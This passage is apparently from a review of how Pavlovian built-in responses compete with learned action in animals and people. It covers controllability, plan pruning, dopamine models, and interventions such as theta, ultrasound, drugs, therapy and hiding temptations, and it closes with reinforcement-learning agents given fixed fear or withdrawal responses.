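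Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, turn this idea into a calculation. A Pavlovian predictor learns one reward rate for each cue. An instrumental predictor learns a separate rate for each combination of cue and action, so it can capture everything the Pavlovian one can and more. But it has less data for each estimate, so it is more likely to mistake luck for a pattern. Someone who presses a button twice and wins twice may conclude that pressing works, when the machine would have paid out anyway. The Pavlovian predictor is therefore the better one to rely on when actions make no difference to the outcome.

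In their model, ω is the probability that outcomes are uncontrollable, given what the person has seen so far. The model tracks it through the log odds, L, where ω = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). After each trial, L changes according to which predictor gave the actual outcome the higher probability:

after a reward: L ← L + ln(rate for the cue / rate for the cue and action)

after no reward: L ← L + ln((1 − rate for the cue) / (1 − rate for the cue and action))

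Suppose a cue has been followed by reward on 50 per cent of all trials but on 80 per cent of trials with a press. Dorfman and Gershman start L at 0.5, which makes ω 0.62. If the person presses and wins, L falls by 0.47 and ω drops to 0.51. If they press and don't win, L rises by 0.92 and ω rises to 0.80. A failure therefore changes L about twice as much as a win, but if pressing really does win 80 per cent of the time, wins are four times as common as failures. L then falls by about 0.19 per press on average, and the Pavlovian influence fades.

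To test this, Dorfman and Gershman ran two online go/no-go experiments in which people could win money but not lose it. Pressing the space bar for one coloured shape, or not pressing it for another, won money 75 per cent of the time. The researchers varied the amount of control with a third shape, the decoy. Pressing for the decoy won half the time in the low-control condition and 80 per cent of the time in the high-control condition. Each shape appeared 40 times per condition. The first experiment used different people in each condition, with a final sample of 185. In the second, 129 people did both conditions.

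The researchers measured the Pavlovian bias as accuracy on the shape where pressing was correct minus accuracy on the shape where holding back was correct. The bias was larger under low control in both experiments, even though those two shapes had the same payoffs in both conditions. Experience with the decoy had apparently affected how people treated the other shapes. A general habit of pressing can't explain this, because the high-control decoy paid more for presses and so should have strengthened that habit, making the bias larger under high control.

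The effects were small, though (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations), and barely reached statistical significance in both experiments. The researchers had also excluded about three in ten recruits for poor accuracy, who may have included some of the most biased people. The stronger evidence that ω changes is that a model that updated it from trial to trial explained people's choices much better than one that kept it fixed.

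*Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh, 2021) applied the same model to two older go/no-go experiments that included losses. The model again did better than models with a fixed weight, but less decisively. When its estimate of ω was high, scalp electrodes picked up less theta activity, a slow rhythm, over the middle of the frontal cortex. Earlier research had linked this rhythm to suppressing the Pavlovian bias. The behaviour only partly fitted the theory. As ω rose, people became more inclined to press for wins, but not to hold back when facing losses. Gershman and colleagues suggest that most people began with optimistic expectations, so even the losing pictures encouraged them to press early on, when ω was high.

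*Adolescents flexibly adapt action selection based on controllability inferences* cites several other experiments, in animals and people, in which Pavlovian responding was also weaker when outcomes were controllable than when they were not.

The omission schedule is a hard case for this theory because it gives the pigeon complete control over the grain. A bird that sometimes pecks and sometimes holds back gets plenty of evidence of that control, so its ω should fall towards zero and the pecking should stop. Some pigeons nearly stopped, but others kept pecking. Dorfman and Gershman leave negative automaintenance as a problem for future versions of their model. Perhaps experience can lower ω only to a minimum set by evolution, which differs between birds.

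### Plans that stop at a large loss

Besides competing with a finished decision, the Pavlovian response can influence how people reach it. A planner searching through a tree of possible choices soon faces too many branches, since eight successive choices between two options make 256 sequences. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) proposed that when people imagine a move that leads to a large loss, they cut the tree down by not considering what comes after it.

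Forty-six volunteers did a task with six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two different boxes, and each move had a fixed gain or loss. The volunteers learned these connections and then planned sequences of up to eight moves to earn as much as possible. On half of the trials, they had to enter the whole sequence before seeing any of it carried out. The largest gain from a single move was 140, and the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on which of three groups the volunteer was in.

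People in the first group had two equally good routes when they started from one of the boxes with three moves to make. Each route totaled −20, but one went through the loss of 140 and then the gain of 140, while the other avoided both. People reliably took the second route. Their total was no lower as a result, and ignoring everything beyond the large loss nearly halved the number of sequences they had to consider.

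For the group whose largest loss was 70, the route through the loss added up to +50, so avoiding the loss was now a mistake. When the problem was only three moves long, people took the loss and collected the larger gain that followed. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain.

To find out why, Huys and colleagues fitted a series of models to the choices. A model that searches every branch to the end predicted 77 per cent of them. Letting the search stop at random after any move improved the fit, and adding a separate chance of stopping after a large loss improved it further. Suppose a move that loses 70 is followed by one that gains 140, for a total of +70. A person with a 60 per cent chance of stopping at the loss counts only 40 per cent of the later gain on average, so the route appears to be worth −70 + 0.4 ×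 140 = −14.

Forty of the 46 people were more likely to stop a line of thought after a large loss than after other moves. The tendency was about as strong in the group where it hurt results most as in the group where it did not hurt them. Huys and colleagues call it Pavlovian because a large loss triggers it regardless of how much it hurts results. They compare it to the way a cue for shock suppresses a rat's lever pressing, though here the loss suppresses a line of thought.

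Models still needed a separate tendency to stop at large losses even when they allowed for people disliking losses more than they liked gains, which would also keep people off those routes. People did weight losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains of the same size, but adding this to the best model did not improve the fit.

The same experiment also showed a simpler kind of Pavlovian approach. One move lost people 20 but led to a box from which they could gain 140. With at least two moves left, they correctly made it about 90 per cent of the time. With only one move left, they could not collect the gain, and the other key would have earned them 20, but they still moved to the box on about 40 per cent of these trials. The box's usual value attracted them even when they could not benefit from it, much as the light attracted the agent in the maze. With this attraction included, the model predicted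 91 per cent of choices.

Researchers can't directly observe a person ceasing to consider a branch, so the evidence for pruning comes entirely from which model best fits the choices. The experiment also doesn't show that the rule is innate. People might learn over a lifetime that plans beginning with a large loss are rarely worth completing, and an hour and a half in a laboratory might be too short to unlearn this. The rule would still be inflexible, but it would be closer to a mental habit than to a hardwired response like a pigeon's pecking.

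### Pavlovian values that come from a model

Like planning, the Pavlovian system can adapt to new circumstances. The rats that suddenly approached the salt lever were responding to a change in their bodies that they had never experienced before. Dayan and Berridge argue that a stored value cannot explain this. A learning rule like the one for V summarises past outcomes, and every squirt of brine had been disgusting. The lever's stored value would therefore have been negative on the day of the test and stayed negative until the rats tasted the salt again and liked it.

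The rats must therefore have learned what the lever predicted as well as how bad it was. When the lever appeared, they could combine their expectation of salt with their current need for it to arrive at a new value. Dayan and Berridge call this model-based because it relies on knowledge of how events are connected. The rats did not change their behaviour towards a lever that signalled sugar or one that signalled nothing, so the drugs had not just made all levers more attractive.

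The value was flexible, but the rats only switched from one innate response to another, and neither response affected whether the salt arrived. "Pavlovian" therefore describes how the prediction leads to a movement, and the prediction itself can be sophisticated.

Later work on dopamine, a chemical that brain cells release in response to rewards and their cues, supports some of this. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) let rats eat until food was less attractive, then presented a cue for it. The cue triggered less dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens than before, although the rats had not yet experienced the cue with the less attractive food.

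However, a rapid change of value may not require planning. The model in *Reward Bases* stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values according to the animal's current needs, so a change in need immediately changes the value of a cue, without a search through future events. A similar scheme might explain the salt lever if the brain kept a separate value for salt and a salt shortage could reverse the sign of its weight. The animal would need to know which type of reward was coming, but little else about the world.

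Not all Pavlovian responses adjust. As the transfer experiments showed, a cue can keep sending a rat to a lever for food that has made it ill. One explanation is that the animal has two kinds of Pavlovian value, and the stored kind now controls the response. Dayan and Berridge suggest another, which they call defocusing. With long training, a precise expectation such as "watermelon" might blur into "something tasty", which would remain attractive even if watermelon then made the animal ill. They propose testing this hypothesis by checking whether a cue for one food also promotes work for other foods but not for rewards of a different kind, such as drugs.

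### Pavlovian learning as a teacher

The models above all produce behaviour, or at least a value that triggers it. In another family of models, Pavlovian learning mainly produces a signal that trains other parts of the brain. In *PVLV*, O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues set out to explain a well-known pattern in dopamine cells. At first, the cells fire in a burst when an animal receives an unexpected reward. After training, they fire when a cue predicts the reward and no longer respond much to the reward itself.

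The name stands for "primary value, learned value", after the model's two parts. The primary value part learns when to expect a reward and cancels the burst that the reward would otherwise cause. Its signal is the prediction error from the earlier update rule, r − V, which shrinks to zero as the reward becomes predictable. This part alone cannot produce a burst at the cue, because no reward arrives then for it to learn from.

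The learned value part fills the gap by updating its values only when a reward is present or expected. When the cue comes on before any food has arrived, the missing food therefore doesn't lower the cue's value, and the cue can then trigger a dopamine burst of its own. In an example from O'Reilly and colleagues, once the sight of cookies in a jar produces dopamine, that dopamine can reinforce walking over and opening the jar.

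*A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) assigns these functions to particular brain areas. The amygdala learns about cues and drives dopamine bursts, while the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, learns to expect rewards and cancels the bursts they would otherwise cause. Separate pathways collect evidence for and against each outcome. When a cue stops predicting food, the model therefore keeps the old association and learns an exception to it. This could explain why an animal that has stopped responding to a cue can start again after a single unexpected reward.

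PVLV covers overt responses in much less detail. Its equations produce a dopamine signal, which can train a separate part of a larger model that selects actions. Mollick and colleagues' overview also shows brainstem areas producing conditioned responses, but it contains nothing like ω to determine the outcome when such a response conflicts with a learned action. To predict whether a pigeon on an omission schedule will peck, one would have to add a rule that turns the cue's value into a peck and another that weighs the peck against holding back.

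PVLV therefore describes how a cue drives learning, but not movement. In a real animal, a food cue probably drives both, so a scientist who recorded only dopamine or only approach would miss part of what the Pavlovian system does.

### Whether planning resists better than habit

Dayan and colleagues expected Pavlovian errors to be easier to eliminate in a planner, because it can predict the harm they cause. They conjectured that habits would be more vulnerable, since a stored preference has to compete with the Pavlovian urge on equal terms. This would explain why the Brelands' animals got worse with training. The animals would have planned at first and then acted increasingly from habit, which would have made them more susceptible to their Pavlovian responses to the coins.

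But the growing value of the coins as food signals could explain the decline whether or not the animals had formed a habit. This explanation requires that the value of the coins grew more slowly than the value of depositing them. Otherwise the rooting would have appeared from the start.

The conjecture also suggests that Pavlovian errors should increase with practice in other tasks, but in people they have mostly decreased. The bias shrank over the trials in both of Dorfman and Gershman's experiments and over repeated sessions in other go/no-go tasks. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because 40 trials with each shape may be far too few to form a habit. People were also still learning the correct responses, and that learning could easily hide a slow growth in interference.

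The pruning experiment is a more serious challenge, because the people in it were clearly planning. A model of limited search explained their choices far better than a model of habit, which updated stored preferences without looking ahead. The participants still made damaging Pavlovian errors. The conjecture assumes that the planner will see the damage, but the Pavlovian response stops the search at the large loss, before it reaches the gain that the person is giving up.

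Planning did help when the problem was small. With only three moves to consider, people accepted the loss of 70 to reach the gain of 140. A narrower version of the conjecture could still be true, in which planning protects against a Pavlovian response as far ahead as the search extends and gives little protection beyond that. The data don't establish even this, because Huys and colleagues did not compare the same people acting from habit and from a plan.

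Dayan and colleagues proposed a more direct test. Damage to certain areas of a rat's prefrontal cortex or striatum can shift control towards planning or towards habit. Experimenters could damage these areas in rats on an omission schedule and count how often each group makes the response that loses food. If the conjecture is right, the rats that depend on habit should lose more food. The groups would have to expect the same amount of food when the cue appears, because a difference in V could produce the same result even if both groups resisted the urge equally well.

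## Interventions that suppress or sidestep the built-in response

Someone who wants to give up cream buns can go into the bakery and refuse one, or walk to work along a street with no bakery. In the bakery, the smell triggers an urge that the person then has to suppress. The detour is a workaround that avoids the trigger. Another workaround is to look at the bun but think of it differently, for instance by picturing it as a lump of plaster.

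Some experimenters have recorded or altered the brain activity that may suppress the built-in response, and others have hidden or disguised the trigger to sidestep it.

### Frontal theta activity

In *Frontal Theta Overrides Pavlovian Learning Biases* (2013), Cavanagh, Eisenberg and colleagues looked for brain activity that signals suppression of the built-in response. They gave 34 adults a difficult version of the four-picture go/no-go task, with 40 trials per picture and misleading feedback on 30 per cent of them. People chose correctly on 88 per cent of go-to-win trials but only 48 per cent of no-go-to-win trials.

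Scalp electrodes recorded theta activity, a rhythm of four to eight cycles a second, over the front of the brain. The researchers focused on the period from 175 to 350 milliseconds after a picture appeared, well before any movement, since people could not respond until at least 1.25 seconds after the picture. People whose theta rose more for incongruent pictures than for congruent ones had a weaker Pavlovian bias (a correlation of −0.55).

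The same relationship held from trial to trial within a person. To test this, the researchers took the go/no-go model described earlier, in which πV adds to the weight of "go", and let theta change π on incongruent trials:

Pavlovian addition to "go" = (π + kθ)V

Here θ is theta power on that trial, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and k is the size of its effect. On average, π was 0.77 and k was −0.67. The multiplier on V therefore fell from about 0.77 when theta was very low to about 0.10 when it was very high, which would remove most of the urge. Two other versions of the model fitted less well. In one, theta strengthened the learned action values, and in the other, it shifted control from the Pavlovian values to the learned ones.

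After the task, people saw the pictures in pairs and chose the more rewarding one. Those who had learned to hold back preferred the go-to-win picture to the no-go-to-win picture as much as everyone else did. Cavanagh and colleagues conclude that successful learners have the same bias as other people and suppress it when it interferes.

All of this evidence is correlational. A person who has worked out the right response may notice the conflict, which raises theta, and also choose correctly, even if theta plays no part in suppressing the built-in response. When Brown University (2013) announced the result, Michael Frank, one of the researchers, said his laboratory was starting to manipulate theta to test whether it had a causal role. A later experiment, *Frontal network dynamics reflect neurocomputational mechanisms for reducing maladaptive biases in motivated action*, narrowed the correlation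 by letting participants choose between two different presses or not pressing. Higher theta was associated with a weaker general urge to press for wins, but not with less biased learning about particular presses.

*Emotional cues reduce Pavlovian interference in feedback-based go and nogo learning* cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a weak electric current over the side of the prefrontal cortex reduced the Pavlovian bias. This is some causal evidence that the wider region is involved, but it does not show that theta was responsible.

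### Ultrasound aimed at two frontal areas

Electric current applied to the scalp mainly reaches the surface of the brain, but focused ultrasound can reach deeper. In *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles*, Koutsoumpari, Algermissen and colleagues (2026) used ultrasound on two areas that respond quickly to important events. One is the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which lies near the midline, close to the presumed source of frontal theta. The other is the anterior insula, a deep fold of cortex on each side of the brain.

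Twenty-nine healthy people each came for three sessions, in an order that varied between people. In one session, the researchers directed 80 seconds of ultrasound at the cingulate, and in another at the insula. In the sham session, they held the device against the head and played a matching sound but delivered no ultrasound. Each time, participants started a go/no-go task within ten minutes, with 320 trials and 16 new pictures.

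In the sham session, people pressed more for pictures that offered a win than for pictures that threatened a loss, as usual. They also showed two biases in how they learned, which Koutsoumpari and colleagues call a learning bias and a persistence bias. In the learning bias, people were quicker to repeat a press that had won than to learn from a loss after doing nothing, which fits the credit-assignment explanation of go/no-go errors. In the persistence bias, they tended to repeat whatever they had last done for a picture that offered a win, even when that action had won nothing, as though the picture itself were a reward.

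Ultrasound changed what people learned from their results. Ultrasound to the insula reduced the learning bias by about 0.8 standard deviations, and ultrasound to the cingulate increased the persistence bias by about 0.7. Neither detectably changed the built-in urge to press for wins and hold back under threat (p = 0.19), although the researchers had expected it to.

Insula stimulation weakened the learning bias but had mixed effects on performance. People correctly pressed more often when pressing would prevent a loss, but they also pressed more when holding back would win and less when pressing would win.

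These differences are causal evidence because each person served as their own comparison and didn't know which treatment they received. The lack of an effect on the urge is harder to interpret. If the cingulate generates a signal that suppresses the urge, disturbing it should have made the urge stronger, but 29 people may be too few to reveal a modest change. The researchers also didn't measure whether the ultrasound excited or inhibited the two areas.

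### Dopamine and serotonin

Drug studies also provide causal evidence, though the drugs act on the whole brain. A review by Guitart-Masip and colleagues describes an experiment in which people learned the four-picture task after taking either a placebo or levodopa, which the body converts to dopamine. Levodopa weakened the link between the expected outcome and the response. Performance became more similar between the two conditions that required a press, and between the two that required holding back.

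The direction of this effect is surprising because dopamine energises movement towards reward, so one might expect more of it to strengthen the bias. In another version of the task, where people already knew the correct responses, levodopa did speed up their presses, whether to win or to avoid a loss. Guitart-Masip and colleagues suggest that the drug weakened the bias by helping the prefrontal cortex, either by improving how it functions or by increasing its influence over deeper areas. Because the drug reaches all of these areas, the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

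Crockett and colleagues lowered people's serotonin by temporarily reducing their tryptophan, which the brain uses to make serotonin. The threat of punishment then no longer slowed participants' presses. This was the only significant effect, so the treatment removed one expression of the bias in people who already knew what to do. The experiments provide little evidence about whether it would help people learn.

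### Therapy and the response to threat

Behavioural activation is a therapy for depression in which patients carry out activities they planned in advance, whatever their mood. If part of depression is an excessive tendency to hold back when something unpleasant seems likely, the therapy might weaken that tendency. Berndt, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Early reduction in aversive Pavlovian bias as a mediator of anhedonia improvement*, tested this in Britain's National Health Service. They randomly assigned 152 people on a waiting list to do go/no-go tasks and questionnaires either around the start of therapy or while waiting for it. The study did not delay anyone's treatment.

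Most participants dropped out before the main comparison, which included only the 23 people in the therapy group and 37 in the waiting group who completed both a first assessment and the next one. The therapy group did the second of these in its third week of treatment. It shifted towards a stronger urge to act for wins and a weaker urge to hold back from losses, while the waiting group shifted slightly the other way, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations. However, the model represented this shift with a single number that always moved the two urges in opposite directions by the same amount, so the group difference isn't evidence that both urges changed.

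Several other results were null:

- The groups did not differ in how much their general readiness to press changed, or in accuracy on the task.
- Overall depression scores improved in both groups, by about as much in each.
- The difference in Pavlovian bias was no longer significant when the researchers included all 152 people and estimated the missing data.
- A strong aversive bias at the start did not significantly predict who would benefit.

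The therapy group did report more improvement in their ability to feel pleasure (p = 0.047), and people whose aversive bias fell tended to improve more. Statistically, the change in bias accounted for the therapy's effect on pleasure. But both changes happened over the same weeks, so either could have led to the other, and Berndt and colleagues say they can't draw a causal conclusion. Heavy dropout also weakens the causal claim about the therapy itself that random assignment would normally support. So does the difference in timing, since the two assessments were about four weeks apart for the therapy group and about one week apart for the people waiting.

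### Sweets and numerals

The other approach leaves the response alone and changes what the animal sees. In *Responses to quantity* (Boysen and Berntson, 1995), a chimpanzee chose between two piles of sweets and received the pile it had not chosen, so it had to point to the smaller pile to get more. Both chimpanzees tested mostly chose the larger pile and so received the smaller.

The chimpanzees had also learned what numerals mean. When Boysen and Berntson replaced the sweets with numerals, the chimpanzee that was choosing immediately began to select the smaller number and collect the larger reward. It needed no new trial and error, so it had probably understood the rule all along, and the sight of the sweets had kept it from acting on what it knew. In a follow-up, five chimpanzees trained in counting showed the same failure with sweets and the same immediate switch with numerals.

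Success with numerals did not carry over to sweets. *Size matters* tested five chimpanzees who had plenty of experience with such tests, using piles of one to five large or small sweets. They still generally chose the pile with the larger total amount, and so received the smaller one.

According to *Brown Lemurs (Eulemur fulvus) Can Master the Qualitative Version of the Reverse-Reward Contingency*, most non-human primates fail the standard task, often choosing at chance or worse. The lemurs mastered a version in which they chose between kinds of food instead of amounts. Vlamings and colleagues (2006) tested chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, and some individuals of each species solved the task. Their performance depended on whether the food was visible and on the amounts offered.

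Numerals are less tempting than sweets, but they may also encourage the animal to think about quantity more abstractly, as Boysen and Berntson suggested. Covering the food removes the sight of it without introducing a symbol, so the effect of visibility suggests that temptation is at least part of the explanation.

### Hiding a treat or thinking of it differently

The psychologist Walter Mischel ran similar experiments with children at a Stanford nursery school, starting in the late 1960s. A child could get a preferred treat by waiting alone until the experimenter returned, or call the experimenter back early and get a less preferred one. In a 1970 experiment by Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen, children waited about 11 minutes out of a possible 15 when both treats were out of sight, but only about one minute when both were in front of them.

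Changing how children thought about the treats also helped them wait. In 1975, Mischel and Nancy Baker left the treats in view and suggested ways to think about them. Children who imagined marshmallows as clouds or pretzel sticks as little logs waited nearly 14 minutes on average. Those who thought about how sweet and chewy the marshmallows were, or how salty and crunchy the pretzels were, waited less than six.

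These results fit a Pavlovian urge triggered by seeing or thinking about food, but calling an adult back is not a movement towards food. Seeing the treat may simply make waiting more unpleasant. Children also consider whether the second treat will come. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin reported in 2013 that children waited about 12 minutes when the adult had just kept a promise, and about three minutes when the adult had just broken one. Giving up early can be sensible when the adult seems unreliable.

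Waiting time became famous as a predictor of success in later life. Shoda, Mischel and Peake reported in 1990 that children who had waited longer with the treats in view, and with no suggestions about what to think, later scored higher on university admission tests. Their finding was based on a few dozen children from one university nursery. In 2018, Watts, Duncan and Quan examined a much larger and more varied sample and found an association with school achievement at 15 that was about half as strong, and that shrank by another two-thirds when they controlled for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability. Sperber and colleagues followed participants from the same project to age 26 and reported in 2024 that waiting time did not reliably predict how they were doing as adults.

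The weak predictions do not undermine the finding that hiding the treat helps. Mischel compared groups of children who differed only in what they saw or thought about, so his results are causal evidence about the effect of the situation. Later researchers asked whether a child's score reflects a lasting trait. It mostly doesn't seem to, as with individual scores on go/no-go tasks.

### Recasting a threat as a chance of safety

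The children in Mischel's experiments changed how they thought of a treat. In *Reframing dopamine*, Lloyd and Dayan (2023) propose that animals similarly reframe rewards and threats, and that this changes the dopamine signal itself.

They start from two experiments that measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens in rats. In Gentry and colleagues' experiment, a tone signaled that the rat would get a shock unless it pressed a lever within ten seconds of the lever appearing. Rats that expect a shock tend to freeze, and about half of the animals often failed to press in time. Yet when rats did press, the shock tone had initially triggered about as much dopamine release as a tone that signaled food. In Syed and colleagues' experiment, the rat had to keep its nose in a port for almost two seconds to earn a large reward. On successful trials, dopamine rose briefly and then fell below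 its usual level, even though a large reward was coming.

If dopamine signaled only whether prospects were good or bad, both results would be reversed. When a cue arrives, the prediction error is the value of the new situation minus the value of the one before it, which is about zero between trials. Lloyd and Dayan explain the results through reframing, in which the rat replaces that earlier value with the value of an imagined outcome, either the shock it will get if it fails or the large reward it stands to lose.

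Lloyd and Dayan give the shock a value of −10 and the large reward a value of 2. If a rat succeeds half the time, and we ignore effort and waiting, the sums are:

| Task | Value after the cue | Error compared with zero | Error after reframing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press to avoid a shock | −5 | −5 − 0 = −5 | −5 − (−10) = +5 |
| Hold still for a large reward | 1 | 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

In their model, a positive error promotes action and a negative one promotes holding back. Without reframing, the errors in both rows push the rat towards the wrong response. With reframing, the prospect of a shock becomes a chance to reach safety, so the rat presses more readily, and the large reward becomes something it could lose, so it keeps still. The built-in link between good prospects and action is unchanged, but it now helps the animal do what the task requires.

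The model matches the rats' success rates and several features of their dopamine, but this match is weaker evidence than it seems. For the shock task, the researchers tuned the model partly to make the dopamine peaks for food and shock similar, so that similarity doesn't independently test the model. For the rats that were good at avoiding shock, the best fit gave almost no weight to Pavlovian influences on whether they pressed, so reframing would have little Pavlovian influence to counteract. The model also implies that dopamine should be higher when a rat fails to hold still than when it succeeds. Syed's data showed a difference in that direction, but it was not significant. Both experiments only measured dopamine, so they do not show that changes in dopamine made the rats succeed.

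Reframing also has to keep working as the brain learns. A prediction error normally changes the stored value that produced it until the error disappears, so the imagined shock should gradually lose its value and stop producing the useful positive signal. Lloyd and Dayan suggest that the brain might block learning during reframing, mark the imagined outcome as imaginary, or use an opposing signal to cancel the error for learning purposes. They have not tested any of these ideas.

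### How far each route goes and what it requires

Suppression is usually incomplete, and it can fail each time the trigger appears. Only half of Cavanagh's participants held back on more than 65 per cent of the later no-go-to-win trials, and the urge influenced their responses more on trials when theta was low. A workaround can succeed almost completely while the trigger is absent, as it did with the numerals, but the response is still there when the trigger returns. Chick No. 3 got to its food by looking above the cup and sidestepping, but it still chased the cup when it saw the cup in the wrong place.

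Suppressing the response presumably takes effort every time, though none of these experiments measured that directly, and Lloyd and Dayan leave the effort of control for later work. Practice may reduce the effort, since people make fewer errors once they know a task well. A workaround takes more effort at the start and less afterwards. The chimpanzees needed long training with numbers before a numeral could stand in for a pile of sweets, but then chose well at once. A workaround can also mean giving something up, since someone who avoids the bakery, for example, can't buy bread there.

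Suppressing the built-in response seems to work more generally than sidestepping it. Cavanagh's participants who did well at pressing under threat also tended to do well at holding back for a reward (a correlation of 0.43), although the two conditions require opposite responses. Numerals helped only when they replaced the sweets. Drugs and therapy may affect responses to many triggers at once, but they can also change responses that were useful. Accuracy at holding back for a reward tended to fall during behavioural activation, as one would expect if the therapy strengthens the urge to act for reward.

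Suppression requires the person to recognise a conflict after the trigger appears and before the response begins. This takes time, and it may also depend on believing that outcomes are controllable, since theta was weaker when they seemed uncontrollable. Reframing can also begin after the cue, and Lloyd and Dayan allow a quarter of a second for it. However, the animal must be able to represent what would happen if it failed.

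Avoiding the trigger requires the most foresight, because someone has to act before the urge arises. In the experiments with sweets and treats, the experimenter usually did this. Young children are poor at it. Harriet and Walter Mischel reported in 1983 that four-year-olds often preferred to keep the treats in view, which makes waiting harder, but slightly older children chose to cover them. An animal without this foresight can still find a workaround by trial and error, as Chick No. 3 did over many trials, if its early failures are not too harmful.

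## Artificial agents with built-in responses and overrides

An engineer can write a response into an artificial agent and choose what triggers it, whereas experimenters have to infer an animal's built-in responses from its behaviour. The engineer can then test whether the response protects the agent and whether the agent learns a way around it.

### Fixed responses to learned predictions

A simple reflex comes too late, because it starts only after the painful or dangerous event has begun. If an earlier signal predicts the event, a machine can learn the prediction and respond in advance. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022) describes a simple way to do this, citing 2014 work by Modayil and Sutton. The machine makes a fixed response when the event is present or when the learned prediction rises above a threshold. Below the threshold it takes some other fixed action, according to *Pavlovian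 Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (2022). In this method, which researchers call Pavlovian control, experience changes the prediction but leaves the response fixed.

The prediction can be about the machine's own sensors over the next few moments, which *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (2011) calls "nexting". One common form adds up the future values of a signal and gives less weight to later ones:

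prediction = (signal in 1 step) + γ(signal in 2 steps) + γ²(signal in 3 steps) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot's signal is 1 when a motor overheats and 0 otherwise, γ is 0.9, and the robot cuts the power when the prediction exceeds 0.6. If the motor will overheat once, six steps from now, the correct prediction is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the robot keeps running. One step later the correct prediction is about 0.66, so the robot cuts the power five steps before the motor would overheat. A lower threshold would give more warning but also more false alarms.

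A response that works can weaken the prediction that triggers it. Suppose a motor always overheats after a warning light unless the robot cuts the power, which always prevents overheating. The robot starts with a prediction of 1 and updates it by the rule for V given earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1. After five successful responses, the prediction has fallen to 0.59, so the robot ignores the next warning and the motor overheats. This raises the prediction, the robot responds again, and the prediction falls again. It then stays near 0.6, so the motor overheats after about 60 per cent of warnings.

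The pigeon's pecking limits itself in the same way, but for the robot the result is damage. An engineer could avoid this by not updating the prediction after the robot responds. But the robot would then never learn that the danger had gone, and would cut the power at every warning from then on.

### Separate memories for pain

Most reinforcement learning agents treat pain as negative reward and add it to everything else, so a large gain later can cancel it out. Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, proposed an algorithm called MaxPain that learns about reward and pain separately. One part of the agent learns how much reward could follow each action if the agent chose well afterwards, and the other learns how much pain could follow if it chose as badly as possible. The agent scales the two predictions and combines them to choose an action.

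Q-learning, a standard algorithm, calculates an action's value as if the best choices will follow. On a path beside a fire, it therefore treats a square next to the fire as harmless, because the best next move is to walk on. MaxPain's second part calculates value as if the next move is into the fire. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, stepping onto that square carries 90 per cent of the fire's pain, so the agent tends to keep its distance, which helps if it sometimes slips. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) develops the idea by sorting the agent's experience into separate stores for the two parts, and reports good results with a small wheeled robot in simulated mazes.

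Agents that store their values in a neural network have another problem. Once they have learned to avoid a catastrophe, they stop experiencing it, and later training can overwrite what they learned, so they do it again. Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). A second network estimates the chance that a catastrophe is near, where "near" means within a set number of steps, the fear radius. The agent subtracts a penalty in proportion to this estimate from the target it learns towards:

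target = reward + γ(value of the best next action) − λ(estimated danger)

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. This kind of fear changes what the agent learns but does not directly control its movements, so it is not an override. An agent that expects enough reward will still go near the danger. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes an agent with a related form of fear that relies on memory.

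*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a driving agent to perform as well as it can while keeping its average fear below a limit. An average can hide brief moments of great danger, so the method also makes the penalty for a safety violation large enough that any course of action that leads to one scores worse than any safe course. For example, if each step earns between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, no course can earn more than 10 in total. A violation ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of its penalty, so a penalty of 29 would outweigh everything the agent could gain. However large the penalty is, it works only if the agent predicts the violation.

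### A fear response that depends on uncertainty

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, by Mahajan, Seymour and colleagues, models an agent whose fear directly affects its movement. The weight ω works as it does in the pigeon model, but the Pavlovian urge is to withdraw, and it grows with the pain the agent expects.

The Q values combine reward and pain. The agent separately learns the expected pain for each place as a positive number based only on punishments, so reward cannot cancel it.

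The weight ω depends on the agent's uncertainty. The agent keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of its recent prediction errors, and sets ω to κΩ, up to a maximum of 1. The constant κ determines how much surprise increases caution. Suppose κ is 2, Ω starts at 0.2, and each new error moves Ω a quarter of the way towards the size of that error. ω then starts at 0.4. An error of size 1 raises Ω to 0.4 and ω to 0.8. If the next three outcomes are exactly as predicted, ω falls to 0.6, 0.45 and 0.34. In the simulations, only the size of an error counts, so a reward that is larger than expected also makes the agent more fearful.

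The simulated agent had to cross a grid to a goal worth 1, and lost 0.1 whenever it entered a painful square. One move in ten went sideways by accident. Mahajan and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts and measured safety by pain and efficiency by the number of steps.

When the weight ω was fixed, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the agent's pain but increased the number of steps it took. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures because avoiding pain interfered with pursuing the goal, and an attempt ended only when it reached the goal. With the flexible weight, it suffered almost as little pain as with ω fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. The flexible weight settled at 0.42 rather than falling to zero because the accidental moves kept producing errors.

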